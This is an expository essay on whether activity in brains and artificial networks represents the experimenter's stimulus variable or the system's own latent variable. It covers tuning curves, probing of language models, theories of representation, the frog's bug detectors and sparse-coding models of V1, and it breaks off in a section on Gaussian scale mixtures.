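# Whether neural activity represents the experimenter's stimulus or the system's own latent variable

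## Stimuli, latent variables and activity

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks usually say what a cell or network unit represents by relating its activity to something they can set or measure, such as the tilt of a striped pattern, the position of a rat on a platform, or whether a sentence is true. The brain or network may instead be tracking a quantity in its own model of what causes its input, which happens to rise and fall with the experimenter's variable. The two possibilities can produce identical recordings within one experiment but different ones under other conditions.

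### Four quantities in a room with a lamp

A viewer looks at a painted wall while an experimenter adjusts the dimmer of the only lamp. The lamp setting is the *stimulus parameter*, s, a quantity that the experimenter sets or measures. Together with the paint, the furniture and everything else in view, it determines the pattern of light that enters the viewer's eye. This pattern is the *observation*, o. From it, the viewer's visual system infers the shade of the paint, since people mostly want to know about walls rather than the light falling on them. The shade is a *latent variable*, z, an unobserved quantity in the system's own model of what causes its input. The *activity*, r, is the firing of the viewer's neurons, which carries the result of the inference to the rest of the brain. These variables form the chain s → o → z → r.

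The letters come from *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by proponents of competing theories of how neurons represent probabilities. The paper cautions against reading every arrow as a physical step. Light physically changes the retina, and the retina physically drives the cortex, but no separate physical event called z happens in between. The inference is an interpretation of what the biophysics accomplishes. The claim that a visual system infers paint is therefore a hypothesis about its activity, and it can be wrong.

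The meaning of the observation, o, also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the visual system as a whole, o is the image. For the cortex alone, o could also be the output of the retina. Either way, o depends on the whole visible scene and so contains far more than s, the one number the experimenter changed.

The viewer's model can also include the lamp as a second latent variable, alongside the paint. The stimulus s and one part of z would then concern the same lamp, although s is a dial position and that part of z is the viewer's guess. So s and z can coincide, but whether they do in a given brain area is an empirical question.

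### From light to paint

The light that a wall sends to the eye is the product of the light falling on it and the fraction that the paint reflects, so different combinations of paint and lighting can send the same amount. Paint that reflects 80% of the light under a lamp delivering 25 units sends 20 units to the eye, as does paint that reflects 20% under a lamp delivering 100 units. People can still tell light walls in dim rooms from dark walls in bright ones, usually without effort. To do so, they need assumptions about which paints and lamps are common and how these combine into images.

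Such a set of assumptions is a *generative model*, p(o|z)p(z). The factor p(z) is the *prior*, the probability of each value of the latent variable before the viewer looks. The factor p(o|z) is the *likelihood*, the probability of receiving the observation if the latent variable had that value. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probability of each value after the observation:

p(z|o) = p(o|z) p(z) / p(o)

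The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Inference goes from inputs to causes, the reverse of the generative model.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the viewer's model contains only the two paints and two lamp levels above, and assumes that 70% of walls are light and 80% of lamps are bright. The viewer first looks through a tube that shows only a patch of wall, and the patch sends 20 units. Light paint could have produced this only under a dim lamp, so its likelihood is 0.2, while dark paint would have needed a bright lamp, so its likelihood is 0.8. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for light paint and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for dark. The posterior probability of light paint is therefore 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%.

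Removing the tube brings a sheet of paper beside the wall into view, and the paper also sends 20 units. Suppose that 99 sheets in 100 reflect 80% of the light and the remaining one reflects 20%. A dim lamp explains both the wall and the paper, whereas a bright lamp requires a dark wall and one of the rare dark sheets. The same calculation now gives a probability of about 98% that the paint is light.

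Brains can only approximate this, and Haefner and colleagues give the approximation its own symbol, q(z|o). They also stress that the generative model is subjective. It contains the brain's assumptions, which need not match the physics of the room or the experimenter's description of it.

### What a tuning curve leaves open

Suppose next that a neuron in the viewer's brain fires at a rate proportional to the posterior probability that the paint is light. The wall is in fact light. The experimenter, who knows none of this, turns the lamp from 100 units down to 25, averages the neuron's firing at each setting and plots the result. A plot of a unit's average activity as a function of a stimulus parameter is called a *tuning curve*.

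The neuron's firing follows the posterior probability of light paint both with and without the tube. With the tube in place, the patch sends 80 units at the bright setting, which only light paint can do, so the posterior is 100%. At the dim setting it is 37%. Firing drops by almost two thirds, and the experimenter may well conclude that the neuron encodes lamp brightness. Without the tube, the posterior goes from 100% to only 98%, so the curve is nearly flat and the experimenter may conclude that the neuron does not respond to the lighting. The results differ because o changed, and with it the relation between s and z.

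The example shows that a tuning curve depends on the set of inputs as well as on the cell. At each value of s, the curve averages the cell's activity over the inputs the experimenter presented, so a cell that follows z will show tuning to s whenever z varies with s across those inputs. The neuron in the example is invented, so the example proves nothing about real neurons.

### Where the two habits come from

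In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) trace the practice of describing neurons by the experimenter's variable, which they call the "neural correlate" approach, to the 1950s, when physiologists learned to record from single cells in living animals. With only one cell recorded and little else to go on, it was natural to vary something in the world and see whether the cell responded.

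The model case is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual cortex. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, cells there had stayed silent when they showed the animal circular spots. Then, in 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell suddenly began firing rapidly. For *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), they recorded several hundred units in 24 cats and examined 45 of those units closely, for two to nine hours each. Some cells responded strongly to a narrow slit of light at one orientation and not at all to the same slit turned 90 degrees. Orientation became the standard variable for describing this part of the brain.

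Location also came to be treated as a variable that neurons represent after *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971). O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from 76 units in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in freely moving rats. Eight of the units fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing one way. From those eight, they proposed that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a map of space. Although they labelled the paper preliminary, it moves within a few pages from showing that activity correlates with a measured variable to proposing that a structure represents that variable, which is the inference at issue here.

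Rubin and colleagues credit this approach with both of these discoveries, but object that it can find only variables that someone defined beforehand. They also point out that most neurons respond to other neurons and receive no direct input from the outside world. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) goes further, arguing from a mathematical model of neural dynamics that a brain doesn't need to keep track of tuning curves, which researchers use for their own convenience.

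Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, worked out the idea that perception is inference about causes in his treatise on physiological optics, published in full in 1867. As *Helmholtz at 200* recounts, he started from the physiologist Johannes Müller's doctrine that the sensation a person has depends on which nerve is active, whatever set it off. If so, sensations cannot be pictures of their objects. Helmholtz took them to be signs whose meaning has to be learned through experience, and the rapid, unnoticed work of interpreting them came to be called "unconscious inference". On this account, people see whatever objects would have to be in front of them to produce the images on their retinas. He also applied the idea to surfaces under changing light, which is the case of the wall and the lamp. *Predictions not commands*, a much later paper on movement, says that the brain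 represents the causes of sensory images and that the images themselves are only evidence.

The idea then passed into computing. In the 1990s Peter Dayan and colleagues built an artificial network with a generative model and named it the Helmholtz machine. *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant* recounts that they credited Helmholtz with the view behind it, that human perception works like a "statistical inference engine" whose function is to work out what probably caused the signals that reach the senses.

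Some papers that adopt the language of inference still describe neurons by the experimenter's variable. *Bayesian efficient coding* credits the Bayesian view of the brain to Helmholtz, then defines the prior over the stimulus and the posterior as p(s|r), the probability of the stimulus given the neural response. This is a legitimate measure of how much someone could learn about s by reading r, but it differs from p(z|o), the system's posterior over its own latent variable, unless one assumes that z is s. Recent work still makes this assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) aims to distinguish two theories of neural probability and frames the contrast between them in terms of priors and likelihoods over the stimulus.

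Haefner and colleagues write that the latent causes in the brain's model "need not agree with the experimentally-defined stimuli" and are typically only correlated with them. They support this with argument and examples from three brain areas, but they have no measurement of how often the two diverge. Still, the claim carries some weight because people who disagree about the neural code agree on it.

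We can say little in advance about what the latent variable z is. It might be a real cause, such as the depth of an object in a scene. It might instead be a construct with no counterpart outside the head that happens to compress the input well or help predict what an action will do. The brain might represent only variables the animal can act on, or it might maintain a general model that covers situations the animal has never met. These proposals give different candidates for z in the same task.

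A more basic doubt is whether the visual system uses a generative model at all. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, written by about equal numbers of researchers from both camps, describes the alternative, in which vision is a largely one-way process that filters the image, discarding irrelevant variation and keeping whatever behaviour requires. If that is right, priors and likelihoods would be much less useful for describing vision. The distinction between s and z would still apply, because a filter that discards the lighting and keeps the paint also produces a variable other than the lamp setting.

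### The same question in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of *units*, each of which combines its inputs using learned weights and outputs a single number, its *activation*. The activations of a layer of n units form a list of n numbers, r, which can also be treated as a point in n-dimensional space.

A *feature* is a direction in this space, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to represent one property of the input. They use directions because single units rarely correspond to a property that people can name. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the activity of one unit may bear on many seemingly unrelated features.

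A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a label from the activity. The simplest kind computes w·r + b, a weighted sum of the activations r plus a constant b, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. The researchers fit w and b on inputs whose labels they know.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers first inspected units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers then turned to probes, and between 2016 and 2019 they used them to catalogue a large amount of grammatical and other information in activations. Barez and colleagues say that drawing conclusions from the presence of information still requires care. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu,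 Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw an explicit parallel with neuroscience, which moved from studying single selective cells to studying whole populations before work on artificial vision networks made much the same shift.

The lamp setting and the probe's label play the same part, as a comparison with a language model shows.

| | Viewer and lamp | Language model and probe |
|---|---|---|
| s | Lamp setting | Label that the researcher attaches to each text, such as "false statement" |
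| o | All the light entering the eye | The whole sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| z | Shade of the paint | Unknown; perhaps what kind of author would write such a text |
| r | Firing of neurons | Activation values |

If the false statements in the researcher's collection also tend to come from a certain kind of author, a probe can succeed by detecting a representation of the author. Its accuracy on that collection will look the same whether it detects a representation of the author or of falsehood.

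Some methods search for features without labels. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. The search does not use the researcher's variable, but that variable returns when someone names a direction based on the inputs that activate it. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) refers to a feature whose name did not fit.

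Artificial networks are easier to study than brains in one respect, because a researcher can record every unit and rerun the same input as often as needed. But a language model is trained to predict text, and usually nobody has specified which latent variables, if any, it should learn.

When activity in a brain or a network varies with s, does it represent s or some z that varies with s in the inputs the experimenter chose, and what evidence could settle this? Haefner and colleagues show that the same recordings from visual cortex are evidence against one major theory of how neurons represent uncertainty if z is orientation, but are consistent with it if z is something else. In a language model, the answer helps predict whether a probe for deception will still work on texts unlike those it was trained on.

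## What it takes for activity to represent a variable

To decide whether activity represents s or some z, one first has to say what representing a variable involves. In machine learning, people often call any internal activation a representation, which makes the question trivial. Neuroscientists and philosophers usually ask for more, and their demands amount to four conditions, each harder to meet than the one before it:

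1. Correlation: the activity varies with the variable across some set of inputs.
2. Decodability: an observer can work out the variable's value from the activity, including on new inputs.
3. Use: later processing relies on the activity as a guide to that variable.
4. Error: the activity can be wrong about the variable.

Neural activity can easily correlate with a variable while carrying little information about it. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes a second on average for one orientation and 9 for another, but its rate typically strays from those averages by 5. Its rate correlates with orientation, but an observer who sees its response to a single presentation can hardly tell which orientation was shown. Decoding the orientation takes many presentations or many such neurons.

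The use condition includes the words "as a guide to that variable" because activity can affect a system's output for other reasons. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a language model that has to continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If a researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. Suppose the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were". Its output is worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the change is no evidence that the model was using the information the researcher meant to remove.

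As for error, smoke ordinarily occurs only where there is fire, so it does not misrepresent fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "carrying information" in a similarly strict sense, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this sense leaves no room for misrepresentation. Harding's example of a mistake is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activations to mark the word as a noun, and altering nothing else, should lead the model to accept the sentence.

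### Who asks for which

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, complain that typical experiments in their field establish a correlation and then claim to have found a representation. They require three things besides correlation. The activity must help cause behaviour that concerns the variable, it must be the only activity with that causal role, and it must have a purpose, which determines when it counts as mistaken. The demand for an exclusive role goes beyond the use condition. If two groups of neurons run in parallel and either could drive the behaviour alone, neither is *the* representation on this view. That seems too strict, since a brain might keep two copies of an important estimate. Still, the demand has some justification, because activity can lie on the causal path to a behaviour merely as a relay.

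Philosophers mostly require both that the system use the activity and that the activity be able to misrepresent. On Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, as Harding summarises it, part of a system represents a property when its correlation with that property helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has made it good at. Correct representations then explain successes and incorrect ones explain failures. Shea's view is a form of teleosemantics. On such theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, where a system's function is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Ruth Millikan emphasises the systems that use the state, and Karen Neander emphasises those that produce it.

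Harding applies these ideas to language models with three criteria: the activations contain information about a property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. The first criterion covers both correlation and decodability, and a successful probe shows that it is met. To test the other two, a researcher has to intervene on the activations.

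Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the information and use conditions but drops the requirement that error be possible. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, while a driver who always holds a perfect map the wrong way round will always get lost. So success neither requires accuracy nor follows from it. This is a good objection to defining representation by success, but a weaker one to the error condition, which requires only that a mistake be possible. The first map meets that condition, since it is a representation that is mostly wrong.

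### The retina

Haefner and colleagues hold that a representation has to be used, so being able to decode a variable from neural activity is not enough to show that the brain represents it. People get everything they can tell by sight, from the tilt of a stripe to whose face is in a photograph, from light that reached the retina. An observer with a complete record of retinal activity and unlimited computing power could therefore decode all of it in principle. The observer could also compute probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to that activity, but on Haefner and colleagues' view this would not mean that the brain represents those probabilities.

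Information theory makes the point sharper. The *mutual information* between s and r is

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

where H(s), the entropy, measures how uncertain an observer is about s beforehand, and H(s|r) how uncertain the observer remains on average after seeing r. If a later area receives everything it knows about the image through the retina, a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that its activity has no more information about s than the retina's. Judged by decodability alone, the retina would be the best representation of faces in the visual system, and the areas that respond selectively to faces would be inferior copies. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Yetman notes, so if it were sufficient for representation, a striped pattern would represent the neurons that respond to it.

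*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing a language model as estimating the mutual information between its activations and a linguistic label. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. On one grammatical task, the activations of the language model BERT contained at most 12% more information about the label than a control that gave each word the same vector in every sentence.

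A common remedy is to allow only simple decoders, usually weighted sums. Haefner and colleagues report that theorists typically assume linear operations are easy for neural circuits, although single neurons can do more. No weighted sum of retinal activity will recognise a face across changes of pose and lighting, so the retina scores low on this test, as it should. But the test still measures information that later processing could read, but may not. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might succeed with good enough equipment, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

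### From tuning to representation

With these conditions in hand, the usual argument from a tuning curve to a representation can be written out:

1. Across the inputs tested, the unit's activity varies with s.
2. The tuning is selective: activity varies much more with s than with the other variables tested.
3. A unit with selective tuning to s represents s.
4. Therefore the unit represents s.

Experimenters can usually establish premise 1 beyond reasonable doubt, but only for the inputs they used, as the wall and lamp example shows.

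Premise 2 rules out only the rivals that an experimenter thought to vary separately from s. Testing orientation against colour and sound, for example, can't rule out a latent variable that always changed along with orientation. This limit applies even to perfect selectivity. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, a set of experiments on how researchers use the word "representation", included an imaginary brain area that responds only to faces. A real study could show only that the area responded to nothing else in the set of pictures. The experiments also separately varied whether a wider network used the response, which even perfect selectivity would not establish.

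Premise 3 is the main problem, because it infers representation directly from correlation and decodability. Baker and colleagues give a counterexample. Many animals flee from a dark shape that expands on the retina, as an approaching predator would. Some of the neural activity that causes them to flee may correlate best with the expanding pattern of light. But a pattern of light is harmless, and it is danger that would justify fleeing. So if the activity represents anything that makes sense of the behaviour, it probably isn't the variable with which the activity correlates best.

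A defender could give up premise 3 and argue by inference to the best explanation: the unit is selectively tuned to s, no other variable explains this tuning as well, so the unit probably represents s. This version is sometimes a good argument. Baker and colleagues describe research on how the worm *C. elegans* follows chemical gradients, which it must do to survive. The worm has a small repertoire of behaviour, so activity that tracks a gradient could serve few other purposes. Activity in the visual cortex could serve many. Researchers have proposed that its early stages encode natural scenes efficiently, prepare for object recognition, and help establish how certain the brain should be. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how many other candidates for z there are, which the tuning curve doesn't show.

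### A probe that is right nine times in ten

A probe can predict a label accurately even when the model does not represent the property the label records. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements, half of them false, and a label s that records which are false. The language model has no representation of falsehood, but it has a binary latent variable z for whether an unreliable kind of author wrote the text, and its activations follow z exactly. If z agrees with s on 900 of the statements, and the 100 disagreements are split evenly between true and false statements, a probe that reads z will predict s with 90% accuracy.

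The researcher trains a probe to predict s. The probe does best by reading z and reporting it as the label, which is right on 900 of the 1,000 statements, compared with 500 for guessing. An accuracy of 90% therefore does not show that the model represents the label, since a probe can achieve it by reading z alone perfectly. In general, if z agrees with s on a fraction a of the inputs, a probe that reports z has accuracy a.

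The other standard measures look equally good. The mutual information between activity and label is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The probe will also pass the usual check on new statements from the same source, because z and s will again agree on about 90% of them.

A model that does represent falsehood, but makes random mistakes on 10% of statements, would give the same overall accuracy with errors on different statements. On the 100 statements where s and z disagree, the probe that reads z is always wrong, while the noisy reading of s is right on about 90.

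If the probe had reached 95%, the activations would have to contain information about the label beyond what z provides. That information might still not be the label itself, because a second latent variable, such as the topic of the text, could supply the extra five points. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to measure how much activations add about a label beyond a chosen baseline. With z as the baseline, the activations in the example would add nothing. But researchers can only choose a baseline they have thought of, and in a real model they aren't told what z is.

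### The frog's bug detectors

In principle, more data would settle the case of the false statements. A classic case from the frog's eye is harder because we already have much of the relevant data. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, describes recordings from fibres of the frog's optic nerve. One class of fibres responded when a small dark object moved into view and kept responding if it stopped there. Changing the lighting or moving the whole background had no such effect. Lettvin and colleagues suggested that these fibres might be bug detectors. Frogs leap at moving things of about the right size whether or not they are edible, and will starve among motionless dead flies.

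The frog's neural activity could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. In a pond, all three correlate with the activity, and an observer could decode any of them from it fairly well. The activity also helps cause the frog to snap its tongue. Correlation, decodability and a causal role in behaviour therefore don't determine which of the three it represents, and philosophers have turned to the question of when the frog makes a mistake.

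Neander's approach supports the view that the frog's cells represent something small, dark and moving. The visual system responds to these features, and a neuroscientist explaining how the cells work would mention them but not nutrition. The objection is that a frog snapping at an airgun pellet then makes no visual mistake, since the pellet has all three features. Harding notes that people who hold this view usually accept that consequence and deny that the cells misrepresent anything just because the target isn't food. They can still allow for error, for example when a damaged cell fires at nothing. But the view is awkward in the same way as in the looming shadow case, because a snap is justified by the presence of food.

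On Millikan's approach, the activity represents food. The systems that use the signal are those that catch and digest, and they helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing in front of them was nourishing. Activity caused by a pellet therefore misrepresents the pellet as food. Critics reply that this attributes to the frog a distinction its eyes cannot make. They also argue that it isn't obvious why the content should include only food, since the ancestors benefited only if the insect was not poisonous and no heron stood behind them.

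"Fly" has the least support, though it is the most natural description in English. Frogs eat many other insects, and neither what triggers the response nor what benefits the frog depends on the insect being a fly.

Evolution doesn't obviously settle what the frog's neural activity represents. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things mostly were insects, and insects were food, so selection for snapping at one was selection for snapping at the others. One can distinguish what triggered the snap, a small dark moving thing, from what made it beneficial, food, but these are again two of the competing answers. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which discusses similar neurons in dragonflies, calls it a defect in a theory to permit several contents where science and common sense recognise one.

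Common sense may be wrong to expect a single answer to whether activity in a frog's fibres represents "food" or "small dark moving thing". *Situated Neural Representations* holds that clauses such as "that the cat is on the mat" are generally a poor way to express the content of neural activity, which doesn't take part in reasoning as sentences do. On this view, the distinction between the two descriptions may be finer than any in the frog. A more radical option, content pragmatism, makes content depend on the explainer's purposes. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that this position is stable and argues that, when challenged, it turns into one of the views it was meant to replace, such as the view that there is no mental content. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* raises a different problem, that teleosemantics specifies what a state represents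 only after someone has assumed that it represents something. The frog's fibres might therefore only trigger a response, without representing anything.

The fibres come from the frog's retina, and what they signal about a pellet presumably stays the same after the frog has tasted several. If a frog learned to leave pellets alone, the change would have to occur further along, where signals from the eye meet those from the mouth. Activity there would be a better candidate for representing food, because it would combine several kinds of evidence about a cause, as the viewer did with the wall and the paper. This favours the view that the fibres themselves represent a small dark moving thing, although it does not answer those who think that content depends on what a signal is for. It also leaves open whether such disputes always have a single right answer.

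### What an observer can learn and what the system infers

Much of the confusion comes from treating two worthwhile questions as one. The first is what an observer can learn about the stimulus s from the activity r, which is given by p(s|r). Estimating p(s|r) requires only paired records of s and r, with no assumption about what the system is doing, so the question makes sense even for a retina or a pond. The second is what the system infers about its own latent variable z.

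Sometimes the second question cannot be restated in terms of s. Baker and colleagues describe neurons in LIP, a part of the monkey's parietal cortex, whose firing ramps up while the animal watches an ambiguous moving display. One theory is that the firing rate represents the evidence the monkey has accumulated so far for motion in one direction. The experimenter controls the display, but the accumulated evidence is a quantity in the monkey's own computation.

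For many purposes, the observer's question is the right one. An engineer who wants a paralysed patient to steer a cursor with signals from the motor cortex needs to decode the intended direction of movement. If the decoder works every day, it makes no practical difference which variables the cortex itself uses.

The same can be true inside a brain. Suppose a monkey earns juice by reporting whether a grating tilts left or right. Some downstream area has to learn which combination of visual activity predicts the tilt, s, and it can do this even if the visual neurons represent something else. The area then uses the activity as a guide to s, and the monkey's wrong answers are errors about s. So a defender of the experimenter's variable can say that the activity meets the conditions of use and error for s, at least relative to this area and this task.

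This argument is strong, but it holds only while s and z keep the relation they had during learning. The probe for false statements works well on texts from the source it was trained on, and someone who only needs to screen those texts can ignore z. On a new source where z and the label agree on 60% of statements, the probe will be right 60% of the time, even though the model has not changed.

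## How a neuron can be tuned to orientation without representing orientation

Repeated measurements have confirmed Hubel and Wiesel's finding that neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, are tuned to orientation. A well-known model of V1 from the 1990s reproduces this tuning, although it has no variable for orientation.

### Images as sums of templates

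In this model, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996, a small patch of an image is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, or *templates*, plus noise:

o = z₁A₁ + z₂A₂ + … + zₙAₙ + noise

The observation o is a list of pixel brightnesses. Each template Aᵢ is another such list, and the latent variable zᵢ is the strength of that template in the patch. The model generates a patch by drawing the strengths from the prior, multiplying each template by its strength, adding the results pixel by pixel, and adding a little random noise. The templates are the same for every patch, but the strengths vary, and vision has to infer them from the pixels.

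Olshausen and Field fitted the templates to natural images under a *sparse* prior, which assumes that most strengths are close to zero in any one image. According to *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues, 2018), the main empirical reason to take the model seriously is that the fitted templates strongly resemble the small, striped patterns that characterise V1 neurons. The usual mathematical description of such a pattern is a *Gabor* patch, a few parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges.

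As a hypothesis about V1, the model gives each neuron one template, and the neuron's activity represents that template's strength. If the template is a vertical Gabor patch, it stays vertical whatever the animal sees. Each neuron's orientation is fixed, like the pitch of a piano key, and its activity corresponds to how hard someone strikes the key.

### Where a tuning curve comes from

As in the case of the wall and the lamp, a tuning curve averages a neuron's activity over the inputs that the experimenter presents at each value of s. In symbols:

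f(s) = ∫ R[p(z|o)] p(o|s) do

The factor p(o|s) is the probability of each image at orientation s, and R is the neural code, which maps the system's posterior to the neuron's average activity. The neuron's tuning curve can therefore change with the images, the generative model or the code.

What we can learn about z from a tuning curve depends on how z is related to s, and Haefner and colleagues distinguish several possibilities. In one, z is a function of s. For example, suppose the brain infers the tilt of a line relative to the head, while the experimenter measures it relative to the screen. If the animal's head is fixed in place, the two tilts differ by a constant, so neurons tuned to one are also tuned to the other. Haefner and colleagues point out that the form of the neural code carries over too. The translation is clean only if each value of z corresponds to a single value of s. In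 this example, it is harmless to call the latent variable "orientation".

Alternatively, the experimenter's variable s may describe only part of the system's latent variable z. The brain might infer an edge's orientation, colour and depth together, and some of the neurons involved will then be tuned to orientation. The experimenter's description is correct but incomplete in this case, and someone who tracks only orientation may mistake responses to colour or depth for noise.

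In the template model, s and z are only correlated. The strength of a vertical template is not an orientation, and it depends on the contrast, position and width of the stripes as well as their orientation. But if every grating in the experiment has the same contrast, position and stripe width, the strength changes with s along a smooth curve that peaks at vertical. The results then look just as they would if z were a function of s, and the experimenter has to vary something besides orientation to tell the difference.

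### The puzzle of contrast

When physiologists raise the contrast of a grating, the difference in brightness between its light and dark stripes, the orientation tuning curve of a V1 neuron grows taller but keeps roughly the same shape. *Contrast invariant tuning in primary visual cortex* (Meffin, Almasi and Ibbotson, 2020) describes the response as a function of contrast multiplied by a function of orientation, so a change in contrast that doubles the response at the peak of the curve also doubles it on the flanks.

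This finding seemed to count against the *neural sampling code*, the hypothesis that activity at each moment is a random draw from the posterior over z. If the posterior for some latent variable is centred on 0.8, the corresponding neuron's activity will fluctuate around 0.8, more widely when the inference is less certain. Other brain areas could estimate the latent variable by averaging the activity over time. Versions of the hypothesis differ over whether the sample is the neuron's membrane voltage, its firing rate, or the presence or absence of a spike. Most of them pair each latent variable with one neuron.

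A network could produce such samples by Gibbs sampling, which updates one latent variable at a time, drawing its new value from its probability distribution given the image and the current values of all the other variables. If the updates continue for long enough, the network visits each combination of values in proportion to its posterior probability. Haefner and colleagues note that such circuits need only local connections, which fits the anatomy of the cortex.

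Suppose that the latent variable is orientation, and that each neuron fires when a draw from the posterior lands near its preferred value. Its average rate is proportional to the posterior probability of that orientation. Let the posterior be a bell curve centred on the true orientation, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees at low contrast and 10 degrees at high contrast, since a clearer image leaves less doubt. A neuron that fires 10 spikes a second for its preferred orientation at low contrast will fire 20 at high contrast. For a grating 20 degrees from its preferred orientation, its rate will fall from about 6 spikes a second to fewer than 3. The tuning curve gets taller and narrower because the probabilities must add up to one, so a higher peak requires lower flanks.

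At higher contrast, V1 neurons fire more for gratings at their preferred orientation and also for gratings some way from it. Haefner and colleagues describe this as paradoxical if neurons represent orientations. Higher contrast makes the grating's orientation more certain, so a neuron that prefers that orientation might well fire more, but it is unclear why neurons representing orientations that have become less likely should also fire more.

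The data alone don't refute the sampling hypothesis, because the failed prediction assumes both that activity samples z and that z is orientation, and either assumption could be wrong. A rival theory, the distributed distributional code, takes a neuron's firing rate to be the average of some fixed function of z over the posterior. If z is orientation, this theory also predicts tuning curves that narrow as contrast rises. Haefner and colleagues suggest that a different choice of latent variables could change that prediction too.

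### An example with two templates

The smallest version of the template model has two templates, one at 0 degrees and one at 45. They are orthogonal, so neither contains any of the other, and each has length one. An image is then just two numbers, o₁ and o₂, the amounts of the two templates in it. A grating with orientation s and contrast c is the image

(o₁, o₂) = c(cos 2s, sin 2s)

The factor of two makes the pattern repeat every 180 degrees, as orientation does. In the system's model, each strength has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25.

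Because the templates are orthogonal, the system can infer each strength separately. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule amounts to an average weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior suggests a strength of 0 with precision 1, and the image suggests o₁ with precision 4. The posterior mean of z₁ is therefore

(1 × 0 + 4 × o₁) / (1 + 4) = 0.8 o₁ = 0.8c cos 2s

If the first neuron's activity samples z₁, this is also its average activity.

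| Orientation of the grating | Average activity at c = 0.5 | Average activity at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 22.5° | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the contrast doubles the whole curve without changing its shape, although the higher contrast makes the orientation more certain. At 90 degrees, for example, the response goes from −0.40 to −0.80. Firing rates can't be negative, so a negative value here means activity below the neuron's baseline.

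The flanks of the tuning curve grow with contrast because a grating tilted by 22.5 degrees contains some of the 0-degree template, and twice as much when the contrast doubles. The neuron's increased activity doesn't mean that a 0-degree orientation is more probable, and the evidence in fact makes that orientation less likely. A high value of one neuron's latent variable also doesn't rule out a high value of another's, since an image can contain a good deal of both templates. So the sampling hypothesis survives if the neurons sample template strengths.

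### From the example to models of V1

The example shows that contrast-invariant tuning and sampling are compatible, but its assumptions make this too easy to show. With normal priors, the posterior mean is strictly proportional to the image, which guarantees perfect scaling. Olshausen and Field's sparse prior doesn't guarantee this. Their templates can also overlap, in which case several can account for the same pixels and a neuron's response depends on its neighbours' templates as well as its own. The example also makes a grating at 90 degrees the exact negative of one at 0 degrees, which isn't true of real gratings.

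A more realistic version uses binary latent variables: each template is either present or absent, and a spike is a sample in which it is present. As Shivkumar and colleagues explain, a neuron's firing rate is then proportional to the probability that its template is in the image. Suppose the two templates and the noise are the same as before, the system's prior probability for each template is 10%, and a template that is present always has strength 1. At c = 0.5, the posterior probability of the first template is 0.100 for a grating at 0 degrees, 0.058 at 22.5 and 0.015 at 45. At c = 1, the values are 0.451, 0.203 and 0.015. Measured from the value at 45 degrees, the response at 22.5 degrees is 51% of the peak at low contrast and 43% at high contrast, so the curve narrows a little as its height more than quadruples. Haefner and colleagues also describe the scaling in models of this type as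 approximate.

Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, used a different extension, the *Gaussian scale mixture*. It adds a latent variable g for the overall contrast of the patch:

o = g(z₁A₁ + z₂A₂ + … + zₙAₙ) + noise

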